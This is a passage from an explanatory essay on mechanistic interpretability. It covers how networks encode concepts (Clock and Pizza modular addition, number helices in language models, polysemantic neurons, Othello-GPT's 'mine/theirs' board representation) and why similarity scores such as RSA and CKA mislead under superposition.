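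Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the Pizza score depends on the difference between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, all three of the following sums equal 2:

| Sum | a − b | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 11 | −8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | −6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which belongs to no slice. Pizza networks make up for this by combining circles that fail on different pairs. In one network that added pairs of numbers on a 59-number clock, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of pairs, and three together were right for 91%.

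Pizza and Clock networks can both match pairs of numbers, a and b, to the correct sums, so they have the same concept of a sum if the test is whether they pick out the same inputs. But they don't ignore the same differences between inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale from 0, where a − b completely determines the score, to 1, where it has no effect. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85.

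Whether the concept plays the same role in the Clock and Pizza methods depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Zhong and colleagues regard them as different algorithms, because the Clock has to multiply its inputs and the Pizza only needs absolute values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

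Whether to call the concepts the same therefore depends on the purpose. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the networks add correctly, but it does matter to someone who wants to predict their mistakes, because a Pizza network is more likely to fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other.

### Encoding and concept in one table

A network's encoding may be familiar or unfamiliar, and so may the concept that it encodes. That gives four combinations:

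| | Human concept | Non-human concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar encoding** | A single neuron that responds to many kinds of ball | A single neuron that responds to fine detail beside smoothness, before anyone understood why |
| **Unfamiliar encoding** | "Cat" in a layer of two neurons that also holds "car" and "poetry" | The chess concepts that researchers had to extract from AlphaZero |

The neuron that responds to fine detail next to smoothness turned out to help with blurred backgrounds, so a photographer might say that its concept was a human one that lacked a name. It is often this hard to tell an unnamed concept from a new one.

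People have learned both of the non-human concepts in the table, so neither is alien. A network could represent an alien concept with a single dedicated neuron, and researchers could easily find and measure that neuron without understanding the concept.

The Clock network belongs with the human concepts in an unfamiliar encoding. Nobody could read its method from the raw numbers, and Nanda and colleagues found it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. The method is trigonometry that people have known for centuries, but the network surprisingly uses it to add. The table has no category for a familiar concept with an unexpected use, and if two concepts had to play the same role to count as the same, the network's concept of a number would differ from a schoolchild's. But anyone who knows the two trigonometric identities can follow each step, which is enough for a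 translation.

### How language models add

Large language models do something similar with ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They found that each model represents a number as a position along a line and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalized helix. The number 27, for example, is seven tenths of the way round the circle that repeats every 10 numbers and just over a quarter of the way round the one that repeats every 100.

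Some of this is ordinary arithmetic in another form. A number's position on the circle of 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle of 2 shows whether it is odd or even. To add a and b, the models use their helices to build the helix for a + b, much as the Clock algorithm does.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the model's activation for that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The helix raised the score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the full activation for the right number and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix. Deleting only the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole activations. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models' representation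 of numbers probably has further structure.

The shape of a code can easily mislead us about the method a network uses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. Yet the model represents the months on a circle, which suggests that it would turn the circle to find the answer, as the Clock would. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's activation from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem, the model gave the unconverted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100). It never answered with a month. A person might well count the same way, so the model's method is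 more familiar than the one the circle suggested.

A regular pattern in a network's representations may not encode the concept it suggests. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the number representations of every language model examined. The same waves appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The researchers then trained a transformer and an older type of network, an LSTM, on the same data. A linear probe could tell odd numbers from even ones almost perfectly on the transformer but no better than chance on the LSTM, although the LSTM's wave for the last digit was stronger. The LSTM's representations also varied a great deal in other ways, which masked the pattern.

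### Can anyone separate a concept from its encoding?

The table relies on a distinction between a network's concepts and the way it encodes them. A critic could reply that nobody can draw this distinction while "feature" has no agreed definition. For example, a neuron that encodes x + y looks mixed if the observer lists x and y as separate features, but clean if the observer lists x + y as a single feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point about sparse autoencoders. Anyone who uses one has already assumed that features are sparse and lie along directions, even though the method seems to find features without human assumptions.

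A network that multiplies shows how serious the objection is. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in similar networks with the numbers in their usual order. They found every frequency present, which suggested a method unlike the one for addition and harder to interpret. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3, and Nguyen ordered the numbers by that exponent, called the discrete logarithm. Two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17.

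The network was using the Clock algorithm on exponents. When the numbers were ordered by their exponents, only four frequencies stood out, and 97% of the neurons in the network's middle layer responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none when the numbers were in their usual order.

One could say that this network represents ordinary numbers in a scrambled order, a familiar concept in an unfamiliar encoding. One could equally say that it represents discrete logarithms in their natural order, a simple encoding of a concept unfamiliar to most people but known to number theorists. Both descriptions fit the same activations exactly, but they put the network in different cells of the table.

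The best reply is to look at what the network does with its activations and which differences it ignores. One of the four frequencies separates numbers with even exponents from numbers with odd ones. It groups 9 (3²) with 81 (3⁴) and separates both from 27 (3³). This grouping follows no obvious rule when the numbers are in their usual order, so the exponents describe the network's distinctions better. Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations. An experiment that altered an exponent inside the network and obtained the matching product would strengthen the case.

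Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three requirements from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to make the activation misrepresent the property. Llama's activations during addition meet the last requirement. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from a plain sum into a question about months, the model answered with the month that matched the sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

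The requirements also rule out some concepts that an observer might invent. For example, if changing the cat direction in InceptionV1 alters the network's answers about cats but not about cars, then saying that unit 55 represents a single "cat or car" concept does not help explain those answers.

These tests can show that a network makes a distinction and acts on it, but not whether any person has the matching concept. Their results also depend on the level of detail, as the Clock and the Pizza show, and the interventions can be crude. To change Llama's answers about months by setting the positions on its number circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make those signals ten times their normal size. They took this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the answer. The line between concept and encoding is therefore unclear in places, but the tests still rule out many ways of drawing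 it.

### Explanatory optimism

Whether people can understand AI systems at all may depend on how much of C_M is alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research has to assume that the alien part is small, an assumption they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within "some explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Under the principle, people can take as long as they need and use good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

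Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing for it. They also leave the "explanatory complexity class" undefined, so it isn't clear which AI systems the principle covers. They model the principle on the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. They hope that some intelligences are universal in a similar way and can understand any other intelligence in their class.

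The comparison between explanation and computation is incomplete, because a person with enough paper and patience could carry out every multiplication in a neural network and get the right output without understanding anything about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress that researchers know every weight in these networks and still don't understand them. A theory of explanation would therefore have to include something that the theory of computation lacks.

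The principle may hold for some concepts more than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that a more advanced AI's concepts of everyday things will probably stay close to ours, because there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people use. In physics and mathematics, people keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones, and an AI could continue that process. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, but they propose teaching people the new concepts, which assumes that people can learn many of them.

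Each time researchers translate a concept, they support the principle by showing that the concept wasn't alien. A failure to translate one is much weaker evidence against the principle, because researchers may have been looking at the concept in the wrong way, as they were with multiplication until Nguyen reordered the numbers. To refute even the weak version of the principle, someone would need a reason to think that no usable explanation exists for most of what a network does. Counting the possible properties of the network's internal states doesn't provide that reason, since training may select only those that people can describe.

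## The argument from mixed neurons to alien thought

Someone who learns that a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars may conclude that the network has a concept that people lack. Applied to a whole network, the reasoning goes:

1. Most of the network's neurons respond to things that seem unrelated to people.
2. Neurons are the network's units of thought.
3. So the network's units of thought are not human concepts.

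Even a sound version of this argument would not show that the network's concepts are alien in the narrow sense, because people might still be able to learn them.

### Are most neurons mixed?

In the largest test, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation, such as "days of the week", for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to the words in sample texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real responses, so a perfect explanation would score 1.

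The vast majority scored poorly, and only about 5,200 (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's responses. OpenAI's summary reports that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

A low score doesn't show that a neuron is mixed. OpenAI points out that the neuron could represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Some scores were also low because GPT-4 explained the neurons poorly. People wrote better explanations, and more capable models wrote better ones than less capable models, so a better explainer would presumably raise the scores.

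A high score also does not show that a neuron responds to only one concept. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and half of the phrases it responded to did not fit. The "days of the week" neuron responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

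The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten texts per neuron, the five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Suppose GPT-4's explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000. Five random texts will rarely mention 2001, so the explanation could still get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 used these neurons for the concepts in their explanations. For a "years" neuron, they could give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with its value for a different year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no evidence that GPT-2 used the neurons this way.

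One short explanation can't cover a neuron with several meanings. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sorted the texts that most activated each neuron into five groups and had a language model describe each group separately. They then measured how often a text written to fit a description activated the neuron more than a random text did. For a sample of GPT-2 neurons, the rate was 64% for GPT-4's single explanations and 85% for the best of the five descriptions, where chance would give 50%. Picking the best of five gives the new method an advantage, and its average description scored only 65%, about the same as the single explanations. Still, the best descriptions used ordinary words for something that the single explanations had missed.

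The case is weaker for image classifiers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes neurons that seemed to combine different kinds of image, including one whose generated picture was part yellow dog and part bathtub. But *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found many units in the leading image models of the time that matched human concepts. Most neurons in language models are probably mixed, but this may not be true of image models.

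### Are neurons the units of thought?

Researchers used to interpret a neuron by collecting the images that excited it most. If φ(x) is a layer's activation for the image x, and eᵢ is the direction of neuron i, these are the images with the largest values of

φ(x) · eᵢ

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, replaced eᵢ, the direction of a single neuron, with a random direction v, which combines all of the layer's neurons with random weights. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the images with the highest activation for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those with the highest activation along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found the same result with photographs in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. They concluded that the activation space as a whole carries the meaning,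 rather than the individual neurons.

If random directions look as meaningful as neurons, there is no special reason to treat neurons as the units of thought. But the result could also mean that people can find a theme in almost any row of similar images. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, without a score. They also acknowledged that the top images don't explain how a network responds to everything else.

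*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the comparison quantitatively, measuring how closely the part of an image that excites a neuron overlaps with the part that people have labelled with a concept. It then rotated AlexNet's activations at random, which keeps all the information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. The rotated directions matched the labelled concepts significantly less well. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), cites this as evidence that neurons match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. Szegedy and colleagues' claim was therefore too strong, at least for image classifiers, where the neurons' own axes seem to be special.

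However, beating a random direction is a weak test. In the two-neuron layer for cats and cars, each neuron mixes the two concepts, and so does almost every random direction, but the direction (0.6, 0.8) picks out cats exactly. Neurons should be compared with directions that someone has deliberately looked for. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reviews work by Gurnee and others, who found that small combinations of mixed neurons in language models can recover a concept cleanly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives mixed neurons as one of the main reasons researchers came to prefer directions, although it also expresses doubt that directions are the fundamental unit.

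Neurons can still be a good level for describing a particular computation, as Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. But their account describes what about 200 neurons do together and doesn't require each neuron to correspond to a concept.

### Several concepts or one strange one

Even if most neurons are mixed and neurons are the units of thought, it doesn't follow that networks think in alien concepts. The argument also requires mixed neurons to represent single unfamiliar concepts. Most of the evidence, such as the varied pictures for the cat-and-car neuron, suggests instead that several familiar concepts share a neuron.

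To show that a neuron represents one strange concept, a researcher would need evidence that the network treats the neuron's different triggers alike. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but the network gives them different labels. It must therefore represent the distinction somewhere, and anyone who looks only at that neuron will miss it.

### How "confused" concepts became "alien" ones

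Another route to the idea of alien concepts starts from whole models instead of neurons. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, drew a curve for a talk in about 2017 showing how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger published the curve in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), stressing that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's views.

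The curve starts high, because simple models such as linear regression are easy to read. It falls for mid-sized models, which lack the capacity for the concepts they need and "rely on confused concepts that don't quite track the real thing". It rises again as models improve. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. He expected the curve to keep rising until about human level, then fall as models moved on to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts". Hubinger thought this second fall might not happen if the person checking the model had help from other AI systems.

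A concept can be confused without being alien. For example, a weak classifier might recognise dogs by some mixture of fur, rounded shapes and grass. Anyone can understand that mixture, even though nobody uses it as a concept.

A later blog post, Synthesis AI's *AI Safety III*, retells the curve but applies "alien" to its middle as well as its end, saying that mid-sized models use "alien concepts that neither humans nor simple visualization tools can untangle". Olah's explanation was that these models were not yet good enough to have the right concepts. The post explains mixed neurons by a lack of room, giving the example of a dog-face neuron that also responds to brown leather sofas because the network cannot represent the two separately. So Synthesis AI does not infer alien concepts from mixed neurons, but a reader who put the two passages together easily could.

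Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted the curve itself. In an exchange quoted in the online discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda pointed out that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, whereas one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The discussion responds that the curve also starts with simple, readable models, so easy one-layer transformers might fit it. Nanda thought images and language need different diagrams.

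Olah then joined the discussion and asked people not to take the graph too seriously. It had been a vague intuition, based on a few informal observations. A digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 are progressively easier. Olah now listed six possible explanations:

- Weak models can't express the right concepts and use messy rules of thumb instead, as the original curve assumed.
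- Models that overfit, meaning that they learn quirks of their training examples, have features that are harder to interpret.
- Models differ in how much superposition they have.
- Overfitting causes superposition, because a feature for one very specific case is rarely active.
- Other combinations of these causes are at work. For example, messy rules of thumb may lead to more superposition.
- The pattern is peculiar to image models, or to the few that Olah had studied.

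Olah suspected a mixture of causes but thought superposition was "really the driving force" in language models, whose features seem to be much sparser than those of image models. This fits the toy models, and it means that a model can be hard to read without having confused or alien concepts.

Superposition remains a practical problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the related effects on a network's weights "a central issue" for explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than just on one example.

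The rising part of the curve has not held up well either. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* collected more than 120,000 human responses about 767 units in nine image models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest seemed harder. But the study tested individual units, so its results don't show whether the newer models had stranger concepts or just mixed familiar ones more.

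### Black and white, mine and theirs

Experiments with the board game Othello show how easily researchers can mistake a simple code for a complicated one. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board, and the model learned to predict which moves could come next. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It had not simply memorised games, because another copy that Li and colleagues trained without games that opened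 with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then used probes to predict from the network's internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which had a hidden layer, was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, but on more than 25% when used on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

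Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some boards that no real game could reach. It seemed to represent the board and use that representation to predict moves, but in a form that no weighted sum of its activations could recover.

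A nonlinear code would have been evidence against the view of researchers who expected features to be directions. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts that Olah had predicted the probe was calculating the colours from a simpler, linear code. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had thought the code was really nonlinear.

Olah was right. Nanda found the answer in about 20 hours, after noticing neurons that responded on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, so in both cases D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. The neuron looks mixed when the squares are described by colour, because the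 two patterns are then opposites.

Nanda later added a third condition, that C0 is empty. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so when all three conditions hold, the player can trap the disc on D1 by moving to C0. The neuron had a single meaning that any Othello player would recognise.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached at any layer.

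| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

A second team obtained much the same result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the best error rate for linear probes was about 24% when they classified squares as black or white, and 0.5% when they classified them as "mine" or "yours".

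The linear probes failed on colour because the network's signal for a black disc reverses on every move. Suppose a direction reads +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. A black disc reads +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. If we write black as +1 and white as −1, for both discs and players, then

colour = owner × turn

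Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned to multiply the owner by the turn, which a linear probe can't do because it can only add them. When Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions where the same player was about to move, it could read colours almost perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves if Nanda reversed its output.

This also explains why the failed probes were correct about three quarters of the time. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but classified disc colours at chance would be correct on 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%.

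To check that the network uses the new directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to its activations. They took 1,000 positions, changed the owner of one disc in each, and counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it predicted on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board by deleting the probe's directions and training a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options, so there was no other linear copy.

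Networks that play chess show the same pattern. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on these networks succeeded when the pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours" but failed when they were labeled "black" and "white".

### What Othello-GPT shows about encoding and concepts

Othello-GPT's encoding turned out to be simpler than it first looked. A philosophical review, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that the network organises its information in "more intelligible ways than initially feared". There may be more structure to find. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for each square ignores the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts.

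Researchers first tested whether the network encoded discs as "black" and "white", but it encoded them as "mine" and "theirs". If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the first pair of labels swaps and the second stays the same. Both pairs are human concepts, and the second suits a game in which both sides follow the same rules. Testing for the wrong pair made the encoding seem more complicated than it was.

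Finding a representation of the board in Othello-GPT would not alone have settled which concepts the network uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a growing agreement that a "world model" is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. By that definition, Othello-GPT had a world model whether it represented discs as black and white or as "mine" and "theirs".

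The case also doesn't show that networks never use concepts that people lack. Nanda could label the discs as "mine" and "theirs" because people already have that concept. If the network had used a property nobody had thought of, the first linear probes could have failed in the same way, and nobody would have known which labels to try next.

It can be unclear which property a network represents, as with the network that multiplies by adding exponents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravity between two objects. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between them, and one neuron's value is that square. One could call this neuron a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for distance squared.

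Part of Othello-GPT's method is still unexplained. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's discs. Changing the internal directions that represent the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use its board representation too.

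### Loose uses of "alien"

Nanda calls Othello-GPT "alien and unintuitive" because understanding it meant thinking about whose discs they were rather than their colour. That is alien only in a loose sense, since translating between the two took only a weekend. Nanda also describes interpretability as "alien neuroscience", and in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares neural networks to an alien organism that has landed on Earth. Olah was explaining why people should be curious about how the networks work, and made no claim there about their concepts.

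Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, claims that such systems think in concepts very different from ours, but he does not base this claim on neurons. OpenAI comes closer to the argument when it suggests that a poorly explained neuron might represent a single concept that people lack. But it also suggests that such a neuron might have many meanings, and its scores can't be used to distinguish the two possibilities.

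## Why networks with the same concepts can measure as different

Single neurons are poor evidence about a network's concepts, so researchers also compare whole networks. They give two networks the same inputs and calculate how similar the two sets of activations are. This score depends on how each network encodes its concepts as well as on which concepts it has, so networks with the same concepts can score low and networks with different concepts can score high.

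### Meaning as position

The idea of comparing minds by their activations comes from a dispute in philosophy. Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that a network's activation space captures meaning, because similar concepts produce activations that lie close together. This fits some findings from psychology, such as the finding that people identify two words in a row more quickly if the words are related.

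On Churchland's view, a concept is a position in a space whose dimensions stand for properties. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody could compare two such spaces. To say that your concept of a dog has the same position as mine, we would first have to know that your dimensions stand for the same properties as mine, which is again a question of whether we mean the same thing. Two networks may also have different numbers of neurons, and so spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

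Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match, because one can compare distances instead. Two maps of the same towns may differ in scale and orientation, but towns that are far apart on one map are far apart on the other. Laakso and Cottrell measured the distance between every pair of activations within each of two networks, then correlated the two lists of distances. Rotating, shifting, mirroring or uniformly scaling a network's activations leaves this correlation unchanged.

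Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four input codes. Three of the codes represented the same measurements of light, as decimals, binary digits or overlapping bumps. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list, which happened to be in order of colour. They trained five networks on each code.

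After training, the distances in networks with the same input code correlated above 0.87. Between networks with different codes for the light measurements, the correlation was still above 0.8. But the decimals and the bumps already correlated at nearly 1 before any training, and the binary code correlated at about 0.6 with each of them. The list numbers were a harder test because they were almost uncorrelated with the other codes, and the networks agreed somewhat less in that case. All the networks also learned the same five colour labels, which pushed them towards the same groups.

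Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. Similar things are similar in some respect, and it can matter which. For example, a landscape may look much the same with or without a tiger in it, but the tiger makes it dangerous.

Any similarity score averages over many inputs, so two networks could score almost 1 and still process one rare but important kind of input differently. This is a problem whether or not Churchland's theory is right.

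### Three similarity scores

The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* says there are now far too many competing methods for comparing neural systems. Three are especially common, and none requires the networks to have the same number of neurons.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works much like Laakso and Cottrell's method. The researcher makes a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two tables.

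Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables. In its linear form, each entry is the dot product of two activations, which means multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding up the results. The researcher first subtracts each neuron's average. If K_a and K_b are the tables for networks a and b, then

CKA = ⟨K_a, K_b⟩ / (‖K_a‖ ‖K_b‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom line divides by the overall size of each table.

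Linear regression predicts each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. The score is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. All three methods give a perfect match a score of 1.

### How the code gets into the score

Liu and colleagues worked out what these scores measure when networks are in superposition. Suppose two networks have exactly the same features, with strengths z, but different codes:

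y_a = A_a z and y_b = A_b z

RSA and CKA start from the similarity between a network's activations for two inputs, i and j. Written as a dot product, this is

yᵢ · yⱼ = (Azᵢ)ᵀ(Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ

The matrix G = AᵀA contains the dot product of every pair of feature directions. If each feature had its own neuron, G would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In superposition, some entries off the diagonal are also nonzero, and these represent interference between features.

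The next step is to compare the two networks' tables by multiplying matching entries and averaging. Liu and colleagues assume that each feature has an average of zero and a variance of one, and that the features are uncorrelated. Over many inputs, the average of zⱼzⱼᵀ is then the identity matrix, which drops out of the multiplication:

average of (zᵢᵀG_a zⱼ)(zⱼᵀG_b zᵢ) = average of zᵢᵀG_aG_b zᵢ = Tr(G_aG_b)

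Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in G_a and G_b. Dividing by the variation within each table gives the score:

score ≈ Tr(G_aG_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) × Tr(G_b²))

The formula now contains only the two codes, not the feature strengths. Linear CKA leads to the same formula. The formula for linear regression is different, but it also depends on the codes.

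The layer that stores cat, car and poetry in two neurons shows the effect on a small scale. Its three directions are 120 degrees apart. A second network could put cat and car in opposite directions, with poetry at right angles to both. Each network can perfectly recover any of the concepts that appears alone, but their dot products differ:

| Pair of concepts | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
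| Any concept with itself | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cat and poetry | −0.5 | 0 |
| Car and poetry | −0.5 | 0 |

Each pair of different concepts appears twice in G, so Tr(G_aG_b) is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The same sum is 4.5 for the first network with itself and 5 for the second, which gives a score of 4/√22.5, or 0.84. If the second network had used a rotated copy of the first network's triangle, the dot products would have been the same and the score would have been 1. RSA and CKA scores therefore change when the pattern of interference changes, but not when the representation is rotated, even though rotation makes neurons hard to read.

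### A thousand features in a hundred neurons

With more features, the score can fall much further. Suppose two networks store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons each, using independent random codes. Each entry of A is a random number with mean zero and variance one.

Each diagonal entry of G is then the sum of 100 squares, or about 100. Each off-diagonal entry is the sum of 100 products that tend to cancel out, so its typical size is 10. G has 1,000 diagonal entries and 999,000 off-diagonal ones.

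- The diagonal entries add about 1,000 × 100² = 10 million to all three of the sums in the formula.
- The other entries add about 999,000 × 10², or roughly 100 million, to the sum for each network with itself. They add almost nothing to Tr(G_aG_b), because one network's interference is unrelated to the other's.

The score is therefore about 10/110, or 0.09. For m neurons, n features and normally distributed entries, the full calculation gives m/(m + n + 1), which is 100/1,101 here.

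If only eight features are active at a time, a suitable decoder could probably recover the same features from both networks, even though a reader would probably take their score of 0.09 to mean that they have almost nothing in common. Recovery requires about 39 neurons by the compressed sensing formula k ln(n/k), ignoring its constant factor, and each network has 100.

In simulations with 1,000 features, all three scores closely followed the predictions. Independent random codes are the worst case, so Liu and colleagues also tested codes learned through training. They trained pairs of small networks from different starting weights to compress the same 1,024 features and then recover them. The networks learned different codes, and their activations again became less similar as compression increased. But the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly,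 as long as there were enough neurons to recover the features.

### When different features score higher

Liu and colleagues found that pairs of networks with partly different features can score higher than pairs with identical features. The scores can therefore rank pairs in the wrong order, as well as being too low.

Each simulated network had 1,000 features, and the two networks in a pair shared between 70% and 100% of them. The number of neurons in one of the networks also varied. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored as more similar than a pair that shared all of them, because the pair with identical features had fewer neurons to represent them.

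In the formula for random codes, the numerator falls by 30% if two networks share only 700 of their 1,000 features. If they also have 200 neurons each, they score 0.7 × 200/1,201, or 0.12. The pair that shared all 1,000 features, with 100 neurons each, scored 0.09. A researcher who used these scores to find the network with the most unusual concepts could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Decoding before comparing

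If superposition lowers the scores, decoding the networks with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before comparing them should raise the scores. Liu and colleagues tried this on DINO and CLIP, two families of image models, using 50,000 photographs and 630 pairs of layers. For each pair, they predicted one layer's activations first from the other layer's raw activations and then from that other layer's SAE features. The SAE features gave better predictions for most pairs, although Liu and colleagues do not give the average improvement.

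The result fits the theory, but it is not a clean test. Liu and colleagues trained each pair's SAEs together, partly to rebuild one layer's activations from the other layer's features. The features were therefore trained for a task close to the one that the score measures. There were also twice as many features as neurons, which gave the regression more predictors.

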